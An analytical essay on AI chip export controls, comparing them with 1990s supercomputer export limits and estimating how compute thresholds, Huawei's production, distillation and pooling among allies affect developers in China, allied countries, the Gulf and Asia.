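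Buyers could also upgrade a machine after it arrived. Suppose a civilian company in India bought the 15-processor machine in the example above, which at 6,900 MTOPS was just below the 1995 limit. If the cabinet had room for 15 more processors, the company could add them and reach 13,650 MTOPS, nearly twice the limit. The upgrade might need a licence too, but a few circuit boards are much easier to obtain secretly than a supercomputer.

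Clustering, which links many computers into one faster system, did the most to undermine the export limits. In 1994 researchers working for NASA connected 16 ordinary processors with a standard network and free software, and called the result Beowulf. In 1998 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, built a cluster called Avalon from 70 computers for about $150,000. It was fast enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest computers. A buyer abroad could copy the design without buying any machine above the export threshold.

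A cluster was often slower than one machine with the same total MTOPS, because its parts took longer to exchange data. The slowdown depended on the problem. When a cluster simulates an explosion, each computer can take one block of cells and exchange results only for the cells on the block's faces. A block with 100 cells along each side has a million cells, and about 6% of them are on its faces. With 200 along each side, about 3% are. A large enough simulation could therefore run fairly well over a slow network. Trying every possible key to break a code suited a cluster even better, because the computers hardly needed to communicate.

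### Which computers could officials still control?

The Clinton administration based its 1995 limits partly on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study argued that a control makes sense only if some important military use requires computers above a certain speed and the government can keep computers of that speed from the buyers it worries about. As ordinary machines improve, the lowest speed that a government can control rises. If it passes the speed required for the military uses, the control can no longer prevent them.

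Whether a government could control a computer depended on how companies made and sold it. It was easy to track a machine that filled a room, cost millions and needed the manufacturer's engineers, but not one that fitted under a desk and came from a local dealer, or one that its owner could easily upgrade. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart concluded that computers of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and that those of about 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Clinton chose 7,000 MTOPS as the limit for civilian buyers in the third group.

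GAO criticised this reasoning in 1998. It found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable, and that the administration had not properly assessed how countries of concern might use faster machines. GAO's own analysis suggested that countries in the third group could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign companies, because subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated sales abroad and had to follow US rules.

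GAO was probably right about foreign suppliers, but the Stanford team had understood the larger problem, which was that American machines were becoming too common to track. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective, because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from linking slower ones together. GAO also called MTOPS an outdated measure. Two years later it was still complaining that the government had not fully justified its latest increase in the limit, to 190,000 MTOPS.

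In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a unit that counted only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits, and gave ordinary processors a third of the weight of the specialised ones in traditional supercomputers. The new unit measured scientific computers better, but a buyer could still build a fast computer by joining many small ones together.

### How AI chips compare

AI training needs faster links than most of the problems people ran on early clusters. In ordinary data parallelism, each group of chips needs an update for every parameter in the model, while a computer simulating one block of an explosion needs only the values along the block's edges. But the DiLoCo experiments showed that developers can exchange these updates less often, so the need for faster links is only a partial barrier.

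The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than the supply of processors for fast computers was in the late 1990s. At that time, Intel, IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and others made suitable processors, and many small companies assembled computers from them. Today Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them.

Thresholds for single chips now go out of date about as fast as the earlier limits on computer exports did. The limit for civilian buyers in the third group rose an average of 1.7-fold a year from 1995 to 2002, and the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Thresholds for whole sites go out of date faster, since the computing power of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year.

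The best argument that today's controls are easier to enforce is that a cluster of AI chips is still made of controlled parts. Avalon threatened the old controls because nobody needed a licence for its components. Someone who tried the same thing with AI chips just below the 4,800 TPP threshold would need about half a million of them to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days. An order that large would be conspicuous, and most of it would have to come from one company. The computing needed for a frontier run also keeps growing, so a developer that assembles last year's largest cluster is still behind. The computing needed to design a particular bomb stays the same, which is why the old controls lost their purpose once ordinary computers could do it.

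This is convincing as long as a government aims to keep a lead, but less so if it decides to sell. In the 1990s officials kept raising the limits as newer products made them look absurd, and something similar has started with chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, had a TPP of about 5,300, so BIS's 2023 threshold covered it and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. The January 2026 policy on sales to China covers chips of up to 21,000 TPP, more than four times the threshold where controls begin.

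The best argument that the controls will become irrelevant, as the earlier limits did, is about a fixed ability rather than the frontier. Suppose a model as capable as Grok 4 would be enough to help someone build a biological weapon. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for text prediction, a training run that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 would take about 8 × 10²⁴ in mid-2029. A cluster of 760 H100s, just under the November 2026 threshold for supplying Chinese customers, could do that in about 300 days. If the compute halves every 14 months, the slow end of their range, the same cluster would need nearly five years. The compute needed for dangerous skills may not follow the same trend as text prediction, but even at the slow rate, the threshold would eventually be as irrelevant to building a model with Grok 4's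 abilities as 7,000 MTOPS became to designing a bomb.

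## Which developers do the limits shut out, and which do they favour?

Limits on compute abroad favour large American companies and harm Chinese developers most. Developers in allied countries, India and Southeast Asia have mostly trained models with far fewer chips than even the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed, so a shortage of money and staff has probably held them back more than any cap on chips would. The Gulf states are an exception, because they had the money but had to wait for the chips.

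No before-and-after comparison can confirm this, because companies never had to comply with the share limits. There was no period in which a 7% limit affected developers in India or Malaysia. Comparing countries that faced different rules is the next best option, but they also differ in wealth, electricity prices and number of researchers. China has faced tight US controls for years, but those controls restrict who can buy chips, rather than how a company spreads its chips across countries.

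The table shows some large training runs with enough public information to estimate the total compute used. Epoch AI made the estimates for Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2. For the others, the total is 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens. Some of these developers may have trained larger models since.

| Model | Country and year | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's run | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
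| Grok 4 | United States, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% | xAI's own, in Tennessee |
| Mistral Large 2 | France, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4% | Not public |
| Apertus | Switzerland, 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% | A Swiss public supercomputer |
| Falcon-180B | UAE, 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% | Rented from Amazon |
| A.X K1 | South Korea, 2025 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% | Apparently SK Telecom's own |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan, 2024 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% | Rented, with a government subsidy |

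The default quota for one middle-group country, 50,000 H100s, would have allowed a training run about seven times as large as Mistral Large 2's and more than 20 times as large as any of the four below it.

### American laboratories and cloud companies

American laboratories can build frontier AI without putting any chips abroad. Their main constraints are electricity and money. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, which would cost about $3.5 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. A start-up in California would have to raise that money regardless of the export rules.

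The share limits would have applied mostly to the cloud companies that own many of the chips these laboratories use, and those companies have much more at stake abroad.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* measured the size of that stake. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for data centre projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute.

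| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country, except China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but very large ones. Their share of the total value could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, because 36% of the value has no known operator. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%.

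The researchers combined the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. They concluded that the US government may have a legal hold over about 76% of global capacity:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The customs-based estimates for AI chips give a higher result. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 18% is outside both the United States and China, and American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the American total is about 82%. This figure is very rough, because the review included planned projects, contained little information on China, and ended before the building boom in the Gulf and Malaysia.

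Legal authority is weaker than control, because the host government has it too. Still, that authority helps to explain why the November 2026 rule is more generous to buyers with American headquarters. The rule may also weaken a Chinese competitor, Alibaba, which warns that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

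### Developers in allied countries

France, Japan and South Korea were all listed allies under the AI Diffusion Rule, so their companies could have bought as many chips as they liked, but they have bought relatively few for training. The French company Mistral said in December 2025 that it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s. Export rules cannot explain a number that small, since it is 6% of the number of H100s in a middle-group country's default quota.

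This can change quickly when buyers have money, as in South Korea. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country's government and several of its largest companies. Even if each GPU were only as fast as an H100, the total would be over five times the default quota. But much of this compute is for factories, robots and cloud services, and no one will necessarily use all the chips for one model.

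The cost of a frontier cluster rules out most companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that 100,000 GPUs cost $3–5 billion and need 130–180 megawatts of electricity. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

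The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. If the processors were as fast as Nvidia's GB300s, one gigafactory would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. In 90 days, it could do one and a half times the computation used to train Grok 4. But many users will probably share it, and frontier training runs will have grown by the time it opens.

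Building can also be slow. In the review of 775 projects, a quarter of those in France and the Netherlands had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, compared with 12% overall. The Dutch projects repeatedly ran into environmental rules.

An ally with money and electricity can buy a frontier cluster today, but only while the United States permits it to buy the chips. Every AI project in the review that disclosed its GPUs used American designs, and an ally would have no good alternative supplier if the United States withdrew permission.

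### Developers in the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia

The Gulf is the most plausible case of US rules holding back a developer outside China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, so it could have afforded a very large cluster. But by the end of 2025 the United States had licensed only about a third of the chips that the Emirati company G42 planned to buy each year. Staffing may also have been a problem. The UAE can pay researchers to move to Abu Dhabi, but a new laboratory still has to learn what the leading ones learned from years of experiments.

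The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, a large model by the standards of 2023, on 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. It did not need the chips to be in the UAE.

In India, money seems to have been a tighter limit than the country's quota would have been. The government gave the start-up Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s, only 8% of that quota, for six months to build national language models. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, or 5% of Grok 4's training run. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's approach as aiming for locally useful models rather than parity with the frontier, so a higher quota might have made no difference to Sarvam.

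Southeast Asia has plenty of compute but few large models of its own. The best-known regional project, Singapore's SEA-LION, mostly adapts models already trained elsewhere, including Google's and Alibaba's. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

### Does hosting chips help a country train its own models?

Hosting foreign-owned chips gives a country very little ability to train its own frontier model. Malaysia is the clearest example. In January 2026, the DayOne Nusajaya site had an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough to supply in 90 days 1.7 times the computing used to train Grok 4. No Malaysian developer is known to have trained a model with anything close to that much computing, because other companies own the chips and decide who can rent them.

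The host gets construction work, tax revenue and technicians who know how to run a data centre, but not the training software, the data or the researchers. A government that seized the chips would still need all three, and it would be unlikely to get any more chips from the United States. The seized cluster would soon be too small for a frontier run. Seizure would therefore be most useful to a country that already had a strong laboratory and wanted to train one model quickly.

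A government can gain more from hosting a data centre if it bargains before the centre opens. Suppose Malaysia required operators to reserve 10% of their compute for local developers. At Nusajaya that would be 28,000 H100-equivalents, nearly seven times Sarvam's allocation and enough to complete about 17% of Grok 4's training run in 90 days. G42's planned share of the chips going to the UAE goes further, because G42 would own those chips.

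Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and code. Apertus is far from the frontier, but its training run was larger than Falcon-180B's, and the researchers did not depend on a foreign cloud company. Switzerland was in the middle group and would have had the same quota as Malaysia.

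Even countries that build for themselves usually need foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies will probably still fill it with American chips.

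### Chinese developers

Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap with the United States. Money is not the main problem for the largest companies either. Alibaba's capital spending reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier.

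That money buys less compute in China. The best public evidence comes from Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its compute in three steps:

1. They looked for cooling equipment in satellite images, because AI chips produce a lot of heat. Four buildings had enough of it for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.
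2. They checked which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in the images, and one cooling tower had what looked like water vapour above it. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.
3. They worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so Cottier and Bye estimated the site's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They thought only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power by their estimate, and 18 times by Epoch AI's higher figure for November.

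In 90 days at 40% utilisation, Horinger could supply about half the compute used to train Grok 4. Huawei's chips probably achieve lower utilisation in practice, but a single Chinese site could still train a model with as much compute as the frontier American models of early 2025.

The Horinger site costs more and uses more power per unit of computing than the American projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost at $6.4 billion and its current power use at 170 megawatts. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with $24,000 in the 10-gigawatt American design and 0.6 kilowatts at Colossus 2. The cost estimates use different methods, so the threefold difference in cost is approximate. A quarter of Alibaba's capital spending would buy about 96,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's price and about 320,000 at the American price.

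The shortage also affects developers' ability to serve users. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters, which would let other companies serve it on their own chips.

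### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than China's share of compute would suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot.

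Other measures show a similar lag. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on data on the length of tasks models can complete. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis when it came out in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

The gap is wider in at least one area that matters for security. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a British and American government test of Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. All of these comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

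Compute may still matter despite the three-month lag, because Chinese developers have had access to more of it than the chips in China provide. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, puts the compute they use remotely in other countries at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. They have also learned a good deal from American models.

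### Do limits speed up rival chips?

Critics often object that limits on chip exports create a protected market for Chinese chips, and they are probably right that the limits increase demand for those chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it cannot make enough for buyers at home.

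But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will total 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the figure is no more than 6%. Huawei's total is also less than the computing power Chinese companies were reportedly using abroad, so if the November 2026 rule cut off most of that, a year of Huawei's production would not replace it.

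The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to get memory for its 2026 chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
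| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and the stockpile of it should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories, its output would rise only to 11% of Nvidia's.

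The United States restricts exports of finished chips, memory and chipmaking machines. The restrictions on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while those on memory and machines limit how many chips Huawei can make. So the production figures cannot show what would happen if a government limited only the location of chips. They also cannot show how fast Huawei would have grown without any controls, since China was already trying to make its own chips before the controls began.

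Limits may help Huawei most in software, because Chinese developers who have to use its Ascend chips find faults and help to fix them. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later said it had optimised V4, released in April 2026, for Ascend. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

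Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs, but it found only one notable developer, Z.ai, whose published training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. It found no hardware information for at least 40% of top models, so other developers may use Ascend without saying so. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

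For now, a middle-group country that reached its American quota could not have relied on Huawei instead. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output, it would supply 44,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than one country's default quota. That could change by 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, but Huawei might have chips to spare for countries that the United States had turned away.

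### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

A developer that is short of compute can save a lot of it through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

By a rough calculation, collecting another model's outputs and training on them takes little money or computing power. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax reportedly extracted from Claude contained 2,000 tokens of output, the total was 26 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5's output in October 2026, they would cost about $520,000, or 0.4% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all 26 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two H100s could do in less than 90 days.

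Limits on where chips are located don't prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because collecting those answers requires only accounts with the stronger model's developer. But the copier still needs a large training run to produce a capable model first, and that model then learns only from the answers collected. Distillation is therefore a good way to stay close behind the leaders, but much less promising for overtaking them.

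American developers have started to block distillation more aggressively. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers losing access to rented chips and to American models' outputs at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says both losses are delaying releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

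It is too early to say how much of the delay comes from the new chip rule. BIS had issued the rule only ten days before The News International published its article, and data centres with existing Chinese customers had 90 days to get licences. Blocking accounts works faster, so it may explain more of the delay so far. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

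### Buying access to models

Most countries can use a frontier model without training one. Their companies can pay an American developer for access, which costs far less than a training cluster. But the US government can take that access away, as it did in June 2026.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

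Allies had no exemption at first. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with stricter safeguards, after almost three weeks without it.

Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The order applied to Anthropic, so the location of the chips made no difference. A French company that used Fable through a cloud provider lost access even if the provider's data centre was in Paris.

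Governments can guard against losing access to AI by keeping a copy of an open-weight model. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 35 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-group country could have imported without a licence enough chips each year to hold almost 50 copies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a basic national service would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They warn that China could stop its companies from releasing future models and that the United States has considered restricting Chinese ones, so they advise governments to keep their own copies.

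This protects a country's ability to use AI much better than its ability to build it. The government would have a model that nobody could switch off, but would depend on a foreign developer for the next one.

### Pooling compute among allies

Allies that could not carry out a frontier training run separately might manage one together. By the rough totals given earlier, countries other than the United States and China have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and American companies may operate half of them. A fifth of the rest would be 360,000, enough to complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. The owners would have to give up those chips for three months, and some are in countries that are not close US allies.

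Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries in a region pool their AI capability, as part of a wider strategy that includes guaranteed access to American models. The EU's gigafactories come closest to this, since European consortia would run them. A regional project could also hire from several countries, which would help with the shortage of researchers. But its members would have to agree on where to put the cluster, and the host country could later cut off the others' access.

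*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a larger project led by the United States. Governments and companies from allied countries would start with a joint pilot, increase their investment if it went well, and eventually bring in the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at a few highly secure sites. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join, and a separate agreement would deny those chips to countries that did not follow common safety rules.

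Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and secure than rival projects run by companies or single states. The plan relies on frontier training being so expensive and concentrated that nobody can easily do it outside the project. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. Both have happened to some extent since 2024.

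American companies can now pay for frontier training runs themselves, so they have less reason to share control with allied governments. Allies would gain more from sharing control, but they would want a firm guarantee that they could keep the finished model. Britain's wartime agreement with the United States on atomic research, for example, did not survive a change in American law.
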